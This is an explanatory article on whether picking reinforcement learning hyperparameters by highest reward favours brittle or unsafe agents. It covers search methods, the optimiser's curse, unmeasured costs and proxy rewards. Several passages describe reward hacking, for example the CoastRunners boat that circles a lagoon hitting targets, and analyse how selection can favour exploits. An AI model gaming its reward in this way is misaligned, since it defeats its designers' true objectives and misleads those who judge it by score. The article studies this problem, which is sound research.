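# Does choosing reinforcement learning hyperparameters by highest reward select brittle or unsafe agents?

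## How reinforcement learning hyperparameters are chosen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot's surroundings, and receives a numerical reward that scores what happens. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward over time. How well this works depends on hyperparameters, which are settings fixed outside the learning process, such as the size of each change that training makes. Researchers usually train agents under many combinations of settings and keep the combination that earned the highest reward. A high reward during tuning does not guarantee that the same settings will work on another run, in a slightly different environment or within safety limits. An agent can also earn a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the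 reward's definition. Few experiments have directly tested whether selecting by highest reward makes such failures more likely than other selection methods do.

### Agents, returns and random seeds

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numerical weights. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, defines the agent's goal as maximising its cumulative reward, or return. In a racing game that awards points along the course, the return is the total number of points earned in one race, or episode. A training run starts from an untrained network and continues for a set number of steps, often a million or more.

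Two runs with the same hyperparameters but different random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's chance events, can produce very different agents. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) attribute this variation to the network's initial weights, which are usually random, and to the way each agent generates its own training data by acting, so that what it happens to learn early affects what it sees later. When they trained 30 agents with one algorithm in a simple maze, the best and the worst performed very differently. They compare an algorithm whose hyperparameters are all fixed to a subspecies of laboratory rat, and a single agent to one animal. A configuration, meaning one complete set of hyperparameter values, can likewise produce a whole distribution of agents, and a researcher who picks a configuration has usually seen only a few of them.

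### What the main hyperparameters do

The learning rate scales each change to the network's weights. If it is too high, one unrepresentative batch of experience can wreck a good policy, and if it is too low, the run ends before the agent has learned much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes a search over learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.01, prompted by a suspicion that aggressive settings were making training unstable. The search led to replacing the default of 0.0003 with 0.00001, the lowest value in the range. Patterson and colleagues advise researchers to check whether the best value is at the edge of the range, since a better one may lie beyond it.

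The discount factor, written $\gamma$, sets how much the agent values later rewards. The discounted return is

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \ldots$$

where $R_1$ is the next reward, $R_2$ the one after it, and so on. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 200 steps away counts for about 13 per cent of its face value. With 0.9996, the value in *Quantum control of solid state qubits via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it counts for about 92 per cent. Patterson and colleagues point out that many researchers add discounting to tasks that have none. In that case the discount belongs to the agent's internal machinery, and they recommend measuring performance by the undiscounted return. So even in routine work, the quantity that training maximises and the quantity that ranks configurations can differ.

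The other two settings matter especially in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm from OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO can include a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. The entropy coefficient sets the weight of this bonus. A larger coefficient keeps the agent exploring for longer before it settles on particular actions.

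The clip range, $\epsilon$, limits how far one round of updates can profitably move the policy. PPO compares the probability that the new policy gives an action with the probability under the old policy, and calls the ratio $r$. It then maximises the average of

$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$, the advantage, estimates how much better the action was than the policy's usual result from that position. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops improving once a good action has become 1.2 times as likely as before, or a bad one 0.8 times as likely.

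Schulman and colleagues chose the clip range of 0.2 because it earned the highest reward. They ran each candidate on seven simulated robotics tasks with three seeds per task, and scored each run by its average total reward over the last 100 episodes. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Clip ranges of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 averaged 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70, and removing the clipping gave −0.39. They then used 0.2 when comparing their algorithm with others. The 2026 quantum-control work also uses 0.2.

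### Searching for a configuration

Many people still tune by hand. The quantum-control researchers did so, and they warn that a fuller search would probably have improved their results. The simplest systematic method is grid search, in which the researcher chooses a few values for each hyperparameter, trains an agent under every combination and keeps the best. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) describes a small grid search that included three entropy coefficients and three weights for another part of PPO's objective. Its author ran the combinations and recorded "the setting with the best result". The number of runs multiplies with each added hyperparameter. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) calculate that seven hyperparameters with three values each require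 $3^7 = 2{,}187$ runs. Five seeds per combination would raise the total to 10,935.

Random search draws each hyperparameter's value from a range instead of a fixed list. A program trains an agent with the drawn values and repeats the process until the budget runs out, and the researcher keeps the best result. In the grid above, the learning rate takes only three values, each repeated 729 times. The same number of random draws would cover up to 2,187 different learning rates, which helps a lot if the learning rate matters and several of the other settings do not. Random search also doesn't need a huge budget to find decent settings, since sixty independent draws have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from the best twentieth of the space, although noisy scores may prevent researchers from recognising it.

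Neither method learns from earlier results. Bayesian optimisation does, as Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, explain. The search fits a statistical model, typically a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. For any untried configuration $x$ the model supplies a predicted score $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. The search then computes how much $x$ can be expected to improve on the incumbent, the best-scoring configuration found so far. For a score that should be high, the expected improvement is

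$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \sigma(x)\,\big[z\,\Phi(z) + \varphi(z)\big], \qquad z = \frac{\mu(x) - f_{\text{best}}}{\sigma(x)}$$

where $f_{\text{best}}$ is the incumbent's score and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal curve. Suppose the incumbent has scored 100. A candidate with a predicted score of 102 and an uncertainty of 1 has an expected improvement of about 2.0. A candidate with a predicted score of only 95 but an uncertainty of 15 has one of about 3.8, so the search tries that one next. After the run, it adds the new score to the data and refits the model. Expected improvement governs where to look. Which configuration to keep at the end is a separate decision, and the usual answer is still the incumbent.

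A different way to save computing time is to abandon weak runs early. Successive halving gives many configurations a short trial, discards the worst, gives the survivors a longer trial, and continues until one remains. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, work through an example in which each round keeps the best third:

| Configurations in the round | Training units for each |
|---|---|
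| 81 | 1 |
| 27 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 27 |
| 1 | 81 |

The whole tournament uses 405 units of training, as much as five full runs, while training all 81 configurations to the end would use 6,561. But a configuration that learns slowly may be eliminated after one unit even if it would have won at 81. Hyperband therefore repeats the tournament with fewer configurations and longer first trials each time, until the last tournament gives five configurations full training. In this example, it starts 128 configurations and uses as much training as 21 full runs. It returns the configuration with the best score seen at any stage.

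*DEHB* (Awad, Mallik and Hutter, 2021) keeps Hyperband's schedule but draws random configurations only at the start, then generates new ones by differential evolution. The search takes three good configurations and adds a fraction of the difference between two of them to the third. If their rescaled learning rates are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5 and the fraction is one half, the new value is $0.6 + 0.5 \times (0.9 - 0.5) = 0.8$. The search then mixes the new values with those of an existing configuration, trains an agent with the result, and keeps whichever of the two configurations scores better. One test tuned seven PPO hyperparameters on a task in which a cart must swing up a pole. The score was the number of episodes until learning converged, so the search favoured fast learning over a high return.

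Population-based training (PBT) tunes hyperparameters during a single training run. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained between 10 and 80 agents in parallel at DeepMind, each with its own hyperparameters. Every one to ten million steps, the program ranked each agent by its last ten episode rewards. In one version, an agent in the bottom fifth of the population copied the weights and hyperparameters of a random agent from the top fifth. The program then multiplied each copied hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8. In a second version, one agent could copy another only when a statistical test supported the difference in their rewards. PBT therefore produces a schedule of hyperparameter values as well as a trained agent. Across 15 game levels, the best agents averaged 106 per cent of human performance, compared with 93 per cent under random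 search with the same number of agents.

Unlike the other methods, PBT selects individual agents along with their settings, which bears on brittleness. Jaderberg and colleagues consider this a benefit because agents that were "lucky in environment exploration" quickly spread through the population, and the others gain from the discovery. But the ranking does not distinguish agents that made a useful discovery by luck from those whose ten episode scores were merely inflated by it.

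These techniques are now also used on language models. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) combines Bayesian optimisation with early stopping. The trials run on a small model from the same family as the large one, on the assumption that good settings for one will suit the other. The search stops a trial if the reward collapses or the policy drifts too fast from its starting point, and it keeps the configuration with the highest accuracy. On one eight-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 58.6 per cent with recommended settings to 64.8 with random search and 73.0 with this method. On a newer and larger model, the gain over the recommended settings was under two points. Gains as large as the first explain why people tune hyperparameters, and any argument against choosing them by score has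 to account for such gains.

### The selection rule is a choice

Eimer and colleagues state the general problem, known as algorithm configuration, in one line:

$$\lambda^* \in \arg\min_{\lambda \in \Lambda}\ \mathbb{E}_{i \sim \mathcal{I}}\big[c(A(i;\lambda))\big]$$

Here $\lambda$ is a configuration and $\Lambda$ is the set of allowed configurations. $A(i;\lambda)$ is the outcome of running the learning algorithm with configuration $\lambda$ on environment $i$, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the distribution of environments that matter. The function $c$ scores the outcome, with lower scores being better, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average. The best configuration, $\lambda^*$, has the lowest average score. Eimer and colleagues call $c$ a cost function, but in research on safe reinforcement learning, "cost" more narrowly means a count of unsafe events.

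Nothing in the formula mentions reward. Eimer and colleagues note that $c$ could be the negative of the reward or an indicator of failure, though their own step-by-step recipe recommends a reward measured over enough episodes to be reliable. Common practice amounts to a special case:

$$\hat{\lambda} = \arg\max_{\lambda}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} G(\lambda, s)$$

where $G(\lambda, s)$ is the return of the agent trained with seed $s$, and $n$ is often five or fewer. This version replaces the distribution of environments with one environment, the average over all possible runs with an average over a few, and the open-ended $c$ with the negative of the return. Each replacement is a decision that someone could make differently.

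In a hypothetical comparison, one configuration yields agents that score 100 on nine seeds out of ten and 0 on the tenth, while another yields agents that always score 85. Choosing by highest mean return selects the first, 90 against 85. A rule that minimises the chance of scoring below 50, or one that maximises the worst score, selects the second. The choice of measure can also change the outcome of real comparisons. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other algorithms, including ACER, on 49 Atari games. PPO won 30 games and ACER 18 by average reward over all of training, but ACER won 28 and PPO 19 by average reward over the last 100 episodes.

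Selection favours whatever $c$ measures, so it can also correct for a flawed training objective if $c$ measures the true one. Jaderberg and colleagues tested this on a toy problem, where the goal was to maximise a simple function of two variables but training could only use flawed substitutes for it. Two ordinary runs, each with a fixed substitute that ignored one of the variables, stalled at about 0.4, well below the maximum of 1.2. PBT also trained two runs on flawed substitutes, but every few steps it compared them by the true function and copied the better one, and it reached the maximum.

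Patterson and colleagues describe a careful workflow with two stages, a search over configurations and then a new experiment with the winner. The search uses tuning seeds, and the new experiment uses fresh test seeds reserved for evaluating the winner. For some of its experiments, *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) picks the best combination for each environment and then repeats the experiments on 20 additional seeds. Eimer and colleagues found that papers rarely report which seeds were used for tuning and which for testing. In their own experiments, the winning configurations sometimes did far worse on test seeds. The second stage gives a fairer estimate of the winner's return but does not change which configuration is selected.

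### What "brittle" and "unsafe" can mean

The suspicion that this way of choosing selects bad agents bundles together several claims, and evidence for one may say nothing about another.

An agent or configuration is brittle if a slight change to the random seed, the hyperparameters or the environment makes it perform much worse. A configuration can score highest partly because its tuning seeds were lucky, in which case its score will drop on new seeds even if it remains the best candidate available. It can also be erratic, producing excellent agents on some seeds and useless ones on others. A configuration is brittle to hyperparameter changes if, for example, a learning rate of 0.001 works but 0.0012 fails. This matters to anyone who reuses published settings in different software or on a related task. An agent tuned in one simulator may also depend on that simulator's exact friction or maze,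 and fail under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of tuning and those of use.

One safety risk is that the score used to choose hyperparameters may leave out harm. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning often count unsafe events, such as a robot's collisions, separately from the reward, and limit how many an episode may contain. A search that ranks configurations by return alone ignores that count. It will favour unsafe agents if the configurations with higher returns also tend to cause more collisions, which is plausible when speed earns reward but isn't true in general.

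The reward itself may also be wrong. Designers often cannot write down what they want, so they train on a proxy reward that usually goes along with it. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in a way that does not serve the true objective, or harms it. A standard example, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), is an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the racing. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

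OpenAI's account mentions no hyperparameter search. Ordinary training on the game's score was enough to produce reward hacking, so tuning cannot be its general cause, though it could make it more common. According to OpenAI, circling the lagoon scored higher than finishing the course normally could. If some configurations had produced boats that circled and others had produced boats that raced, a search by highest score would have selected a circling boat.

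All these claims are comparative. Agents fail under every selection rule, so the evidence has to show that the highest-return configuration does worse than one that another rule would have chosen from the same candidates. The right test also depends on the claim. Rerunning a configuration on fresh seeds can show that its high return was luck, but it would not reveal the problem with a boat that scores highly by circling the lagoon on every seed.

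## Theory: what picking the highest score does

Some consequences of choosing the highest-scoring configuration follow from probability alone. The results below rest on simple models, mostly with bell-shaped distributions. They indicate the direction and rough size of selection's effects, but real configurations can depart from them.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a researcher tries $N$ configurations. Configuration $i$ has a true mean return $\mu_i$, its average over all possible seeds. The researcher sees only an estimate $\bar G_i$, the average over $k$ tuning seeds. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed for decision problems in general that the winner's estimate is still too high on average. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) contain a proof in one line. Let $w$ be the configuration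 with the highest estimate and $b$ the one that is truly best. Then

$$\bar G_w - \mu_w \;\ge\; \bar G_w - \mu_b \;\ge\; \bar G_b - \mu_b$$

The left inequality holds because no configuration has a higher true mean than $b$, and the right one holds because no configuration has a higher estimate than $w$. The last expression averages zero because the estimates are assumed to be unbiased, so the winner's overestimate is at least zero on average. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions.

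To find the size of the overestimate, take $N$ equally good configurations with independent, normally distributed scores. If returns vary between seeds with standard deviation $s$, an average over $k$ seeds varies with standard deviation $s/\sqrt{k}$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar G_w - \mu] = m_N\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

where $m_N$ is the expected value of the largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten, and it reaches about 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. With $s = 100$, three seeds and 100 configurations, the overestimate is $2.51 \times 100/\sqrt{3}$, or about 145 points. If every configuration truly averages 500, the search will report a winner at about 645, and fresh seeds will bring it back to 500. Using 12 seeds instead of three would halve the error. Trying ten configurations instead of 100 would only cut it to 89.

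Patterson and colleagues call this maximisation bias. They conclude that a researcher can raise an algorithm's reported performance by testing 1,000 settings instead of 100, even if all the settings are identical.

A standard deviation of 100 is plausible. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) ran DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, 250 times on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With one fixed set of hyperparameters, about 70 per cent of runs clustered around a return of 20 and the other 30 per cent around 250, which gives a mean of 89 and a standard deviation of about 105. If a search tried 100 configurations that all behaved this way, with three seeds each, any one configuration would have only a 2.7 per cent chance of scoring around 250 on all three seeds,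 but there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one did. The search would probably select such a configuration, and its next run would still have a 70 per cent chance of scoring around 20.

Equally good candidates are the worst case. When some configurations really are better, the top scorer is more often the best one and the overestimate shrinks. It shrinks more slowly than the 2006 paper claimed, because the simulation behind one of its tables contained an error. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) has the right figures for three options whose true values lie a fixed gap apart, with gap and overestimate measured in standard deviations of the estimates:

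| Gap between true values | Overestimate as first printed | Corrected overestimate | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse is also smaller when the estimates rise and fall together, because luck that raises every score equally does not help one candidate beat another. Running all configurations on the same tuning seeds could therefore help, but only if a seed that raises one configuration's score tends to raise the others' too.

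An inflated score does not make the winner a bad choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses this in *The optimizer's curse* (2026): the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate, and the decision may be perfectly good. A small extension of the model shows when that is so. Let the true means themselves vary normally between configurations, with average $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The expected true mean of a configuration, given its score, is

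$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_i \mid \bar G_i] = \mu_0 + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2/k}\,\big(\bar G_i - \mu_0\big)$$

With $\tau = 50$ and the same $s = 100$ and $k = 3$, the fraction is 0.43, so a little under half of any lead over the average is real. The best of 100 configurations would score about 192 points above average but truly be about 82 above, so its score is inflated by 110 points. It is still far better than a typical configuration, and the search has achieved about two thirds of the gain that a noise-free search would have delivered. If every configuration is equally noisy, the fraction is the same for all of them, and correcting the scores leaves their order unchanged. The top scorer therefore still has the highest expected performance, even though that performance is lower than its score.

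Fresh test seeds remove the inflation but can create false confidence. Patterson and colleagues warn that if a researcher picks a winner with ten runs per configuration and then evaluates it with 100, the confidence interval will be tight, but the configuration may not be the best one. Experiments are needed to measure how often a search moves to a truly worse configuration, which is called overtuning.

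### Noisy scores favour erratic configurations

When some configurations are noisier than others, ranking them by score can put worse ones first. Suppose ten steady configurations each have a mean return of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 across seeds, and ten erratic ones each have a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 40. If each is run on one seed, the best steady score will average $100 + 1.54 \times 10$, about 115, and the best erratic score $90 + 1.54 \times 40$, about 152. An erratic configuration will have the highest score about 95 per cent of the time, so the selected configuration's true mean will average 90.5, which is worse than the 95 expected from choosing one of the twenty at random.

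More seeds help, though slowly:

| Seeds per configuration | Chance that an erratic configuration wins | Average true mean of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90.5 |
| 5 | 84% | 91.6 |
| 25 | 41% | 95.9 |
| 100 | 2% | 99.8 |

Of the theoretical results, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that selecting by highest return favours brittle agents, because "brittle" can mean varying widely across seeds. It depends on the candidates including erratic configurations, on those configurations not performing very poorly on average, and on the researcher using few seeds. Even erratic configurations that averaged only 50 would still win about four times in ten with a single seed.

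Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) make the same argument about trained agents in *Let's Play Again*. Choosing the agent with the highest single score favours agents whose scores vary widely. A mean over a handful of games is still noisy, so choosing by it has the same bias to a lesser degree. The bias grows with the number of agents compared and the variability of their scores, and shrinks with more test games.

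To measure how much a single agent's scores vary, Clary and colleagues trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then had each trained agent play 100 games. The scores of PPO agents at Breakout covered nearly the whole range possible on the game's first level. At Q\*bert, the scores of agents trained with A2C fell into two clusters, and their mean of 2,425 was among the scores they least often achieved. The experiment involved no hyperparameter search, so it shows that the necessary spread exists but not how often tuning selects for it. Removing this kind of noise takes relatively little compute, because replaying a trained agent requires far less than training another one.

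Spread also differs between configurations of one algorithm. When Patterson and colleagues varied DQN's learning rate on Cartpole in their benchmark study, a rate of $2^{-10}$ gave the highest best-case return, $2^{-9}$ the highest mean and $2^{-7}$ the highest worst case. Even with unlimited seeds, a researcher who maximises the mean would pass over the setting that best avoids catastrophic failure, because the mean puts no separate weight on failures. But in Puddle World, a navigation task, a high mean and reliability did not conflict. Runs again fell into a good and a bad cluster, and smaller learning rates made the good cluster more likely, which raised both.

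The number of seeds needed to tell candidates apart depends heavily on the task. In the same study, the researchers used a large pool of runs to simulate 10,000 papers that each tuned and then ranked four algorithms. With three runs per configuration, the ranking was wrong in 47 per cent of the simulated papers on Acrobot and 7 per cent on Cartpole. With 30 runs, the figures were 22 per cent and zero. These are errors in ranking algorithms rather than in choosing configurations, but both kinds of error come from picking the highest of several noisy scores.

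### A cost that the score leaves out

Luck is not the only thing that can come along with a high score. Suppose each configuration also has a cost, such as its average number of collisions per episode, and nobody looks at it during tuning. Let return and cost be jointly normal across configurations with correlation $r$, and let cost have mean $\mu_C$ and standard deviation $\sigma_C$. Under joint normality, a configuration whose return is $z$ standard deviations above average has an expected cost of $\mu_C + r z \sigma_C$. The winner of $N$ is on average $m_N$ standard deviations above, so

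$$\mathbb{E}[C_w] = \mu_C + r\,m_N\,\sigma_C$$

For a mean cost of 20, a standard deviation of 5 and a cost budget of 25, the winner's expected cost is as follows:

| Correlation between return and cost | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 24.6 | 27.5 |
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| −0.6 | 15.4 | 12.5 |

With a correlation of 0.6, the winner's expected cost exceeds the budget once the search covers about 13 configurations. A configuration drawn at random would exceed the budget 16 per cent of the time, and the winner of 100 would exceed it about 73 per cent of the time. With a correlation of −0.6, the risk for the winner of 100 falls to roughly one in a thousand, so choosing by return alone makes an unsafe choice much less likely. Whether choosing by return raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on the sign of $r$, which cannot be determined from theory and has to come from experiments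 that measure reward and cost separately.

The correlation in the formula is between cost and *measured* return, and seed noise weakens it. In the earlier example with $\tau = 50$, $s = 100$ and three seeds, a correlation of 0.6 between cost and true mean return becomes about 0.39 between cost and score, provided that luck on the tuning seeds is unrelated to a configuration's average cost. The winner of 100 configurations then has an expected cost of 24.9, just inside the budget. Adding tuning seeds, the standard remedy for lucky winners, raises that figure back towards 27.5, because selecting more accurately for true return also selects more strongly for anything correlated with it.

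Joint normality is a strong assumption, and a recent result shows what survives without it. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, study a language model trained to raise a reward $R$ while paying a penalty for drifting from the original, or base, model. The penalty has weight $\lambda$ and multiplies the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For any second quantity $C$ measured on the same outputs, they prove that optimal training changes its average by

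$$\Delta C = \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(C,\ \frac{e^{R/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{R/\lambda}]}\right)$$

The covariance is taken over the base model's outputs. Under a heavy penalty, the change is approximately $\mathrm{Cov}(C, R)/\lambda$, so the sign of the ordinary covariance determines its direction, as in the normal model. Under a light penalty, the exponential gives most of the weight to the few outputs with the highest reward. The theorem concerns a model's outputs and a particular form of training, so it applies to tuning only by analogy. But it points to a weakness in the simple formula, which relies on the overall correlation. Among most configurations of a delivery robot, higher return might go with fewer collisions, because competent robots bump into less, but among the very fastest it might go with more. The overall correlation would be negative, yet a large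 search would still select a collision-prone robot.

### When the score is itself a proxy

A reward that misstates the objective raises the same question, with true reward in place of cost. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe to optimise at all. They call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders:

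$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are a policy's expected returns under the two functions. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a change that raises proxy return can never lower true return.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room equally, but the proxy rewards only the attic. A robot that cleans just the attic gets a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. A robot that cleans the other two rooms gets a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2, so choosing by proxy return selects the worse robot. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, a robot with a higher proxy return never has a lower true return.

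Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return, or if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The same holds over only the policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy. But for any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, every true reward has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

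Tuning is a choice from a finite set, so the impossibility result does not apply to it. The possibility result guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and the designer has usually written a proxy without knowing which agents the search will produce. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict, since a hackable proxy need not lead to any hacking. For example, when someone keeps only the top scorer, a proxy that ranks the 40th and 41st candidates in the wrong order does no damage. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and counts as reward hacking only cases where optimising the proxy leaves true reward lower than the base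 policy's.

These definitions say whether a reversal can occur. To estimate how much true reward the top scorer delivers, write the proxy as $U = V + X$, with $V$ the true reward and $X$ an error. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and normal, the expected true reward given the proxy has the same form as the correction for lucky seeds, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show:

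$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \mathbb{E}[V] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\,\big(u - \mathbb{E}[U]\big)$$

If the error varies as much as the true reward, half of the apparent gain is real. Expected true reward always rises with the proxy, so a more extensive search wastes effort but does no harm. Unlike seed noise, this error does not shrink as the researcher adds seeds.

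The reassuring part of this result depends on the error's tail, that is, on how quickly extreme errors become rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work this out for candidates whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold $t$, which is close to what selection does, since the best of 100 is roughly a draw from the top hundredth. Suppose that error and true reward are independent. If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and true reward has no upper limit, then the expected true reward of the survivors grows without bound as $t$ rises. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true reward, then

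$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

As the bar rises, the average true reward of the candidates that clear it approaches that of a random draw. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. A heavy-tailed quantity reaches a high total most easily through a single huge value, so a candidate that clears a very high bar almost certainly did so through an enormous error, which carries no information about its true reward.

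An invented case shows how this might look in tuning. Let one configuration in 100 produce an agent that finds an exploit worth a very large and widely varying bonus, unrelated to how good the agent otherwise is, and let the proxy be accurate for the rest. The table compares this with a proxy whose error is normal and varies as much as true reward. It lists the winner's expected true reward, in standard deviations above the average configuration:

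| Configurations tried | Normal error | Rare large exploit | Chance that an exploit is among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.39 | 10% |
| 30 | 1.44 | 1.51 | 26% |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.92 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.00 | over 99.9% |

More search always helps with the normal error, but with the rare exploit it helps only up to a few dozen configurations, and searching further eliminates the gain. The small search does well because it usually contains no exploit, so its results give no sign that a larger search would do worse. An exploit with a maximum value is not strictly heavy-tailed, but it has the same effect over realistic numbers of configurations.

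The other assumption is that the error is independent of true reward, and light tails are not enough without it. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which true reward is normally distributed, the error averages zero at every level of true reward, and only mediocre candidates, those within one standard deviation of the average, have any error. As the selection threshold rises, mediocre candidates with large errors make up more of those selected, and the gain in true reward vanishes. The erratic configurations described above win in much the same way. If the exploit damages the true objective, the winner has lower true reward than the average candidate.

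Which case applies has to be tested empirically. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks trained to predict human ratings of text, and found reward distributions mostly consistent with light tails, though one test was ambiguous. Gao and colleagues had nonetheless seen true reward rise and then fall as they optimised harder against such models. Kwa and colleagues suspect the discrepancy arises because error and true reward are not independent. Both findings concern learned reward models, so they are weak evidence about a hand-written reward like the points in CoastRunners.

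### How much optimisation is choosing one of N?

There is a good case that tuning should not worry anyone much, because picking the best of $N$ is weak optimisation compared with training. The usual way to make this precise is to ask how far selection moves the distribution of outcomes. Rank every possible outcome by score and let $u$, between 0 and 1, be the share of outcomes that score lower. A random draw has $u$ spread evenly, and the best of $N$ draws has density $N u^{N-1}$. The KL divergence between them is

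$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\,\log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du \;=\; \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This is 1.4 for ten candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase in candidates adds little more than two. The calculation assumes independent draws and no ties. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that in general the expression is only an upper bound. If there are just two equally likely outcomes, for example, the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, however many draws one makes.

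Training moves a policy much further than selection does. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$N$ selection on language models and found that the divergence under reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, since each step starts from the policy that the previous one produced. They write that selection "searches very locally around the initial policy". For hyperparameter tuning, a simple bound also limits the effect of selection, without measuring divergence. If a randomly drawn configuration has probability $p$ of producing an agent with some bad trait, the best of $N$ has that trait with probability at most $Np$, which is zero if training never produces the trait. If the trait turns up once in 10,000 training runs, the selected agent will have it in at most one per cent of searches over 100 configurations.

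Monteiro Paes and colleagues give some support for gentle optimisation in general. In their analysis, the true reward lost by training on a flawed reward depends on the exponential of the error divided by $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty on drifting, so the loss grows very quickly as that penalty weakens.

But a small divergence does not guarantee a small effect. Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare optimisation methods, because even a tiny change can alter behaviour a great deal if it is well targeted, while a large untargeted change may not affect anything that matters. The comparison is even less reliable for tuning, because selection shifts a distribution over trained agents, whereas training shifts one agent's distribution over actions. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also found that, on summarisation and safety tasks, best-of-$N$ selection came close to the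 highest reward attainable at any given divergence, while PPO and two other training methods fell well short. Raising the score this efficiently is no advantage if the score is flawed.

The bound $Np$ is also reassuring only when $p$ is tiny. In the exploit example, $p$ was one in 100, and a search over 100 configurations raised the risk to 63 per cent. In the cost example, 13 configurations used up the safety margin. The weak-selection argument is therefore persuasive for extremely rare behaviour, but much less persuasive for faults that we would expect an ordinary search to find several times. It also covers only what tuning adds. Each candidate has already trained for millions of steps on the same reward, and if most configurations discover an exploit, choosing among them will not remove it.

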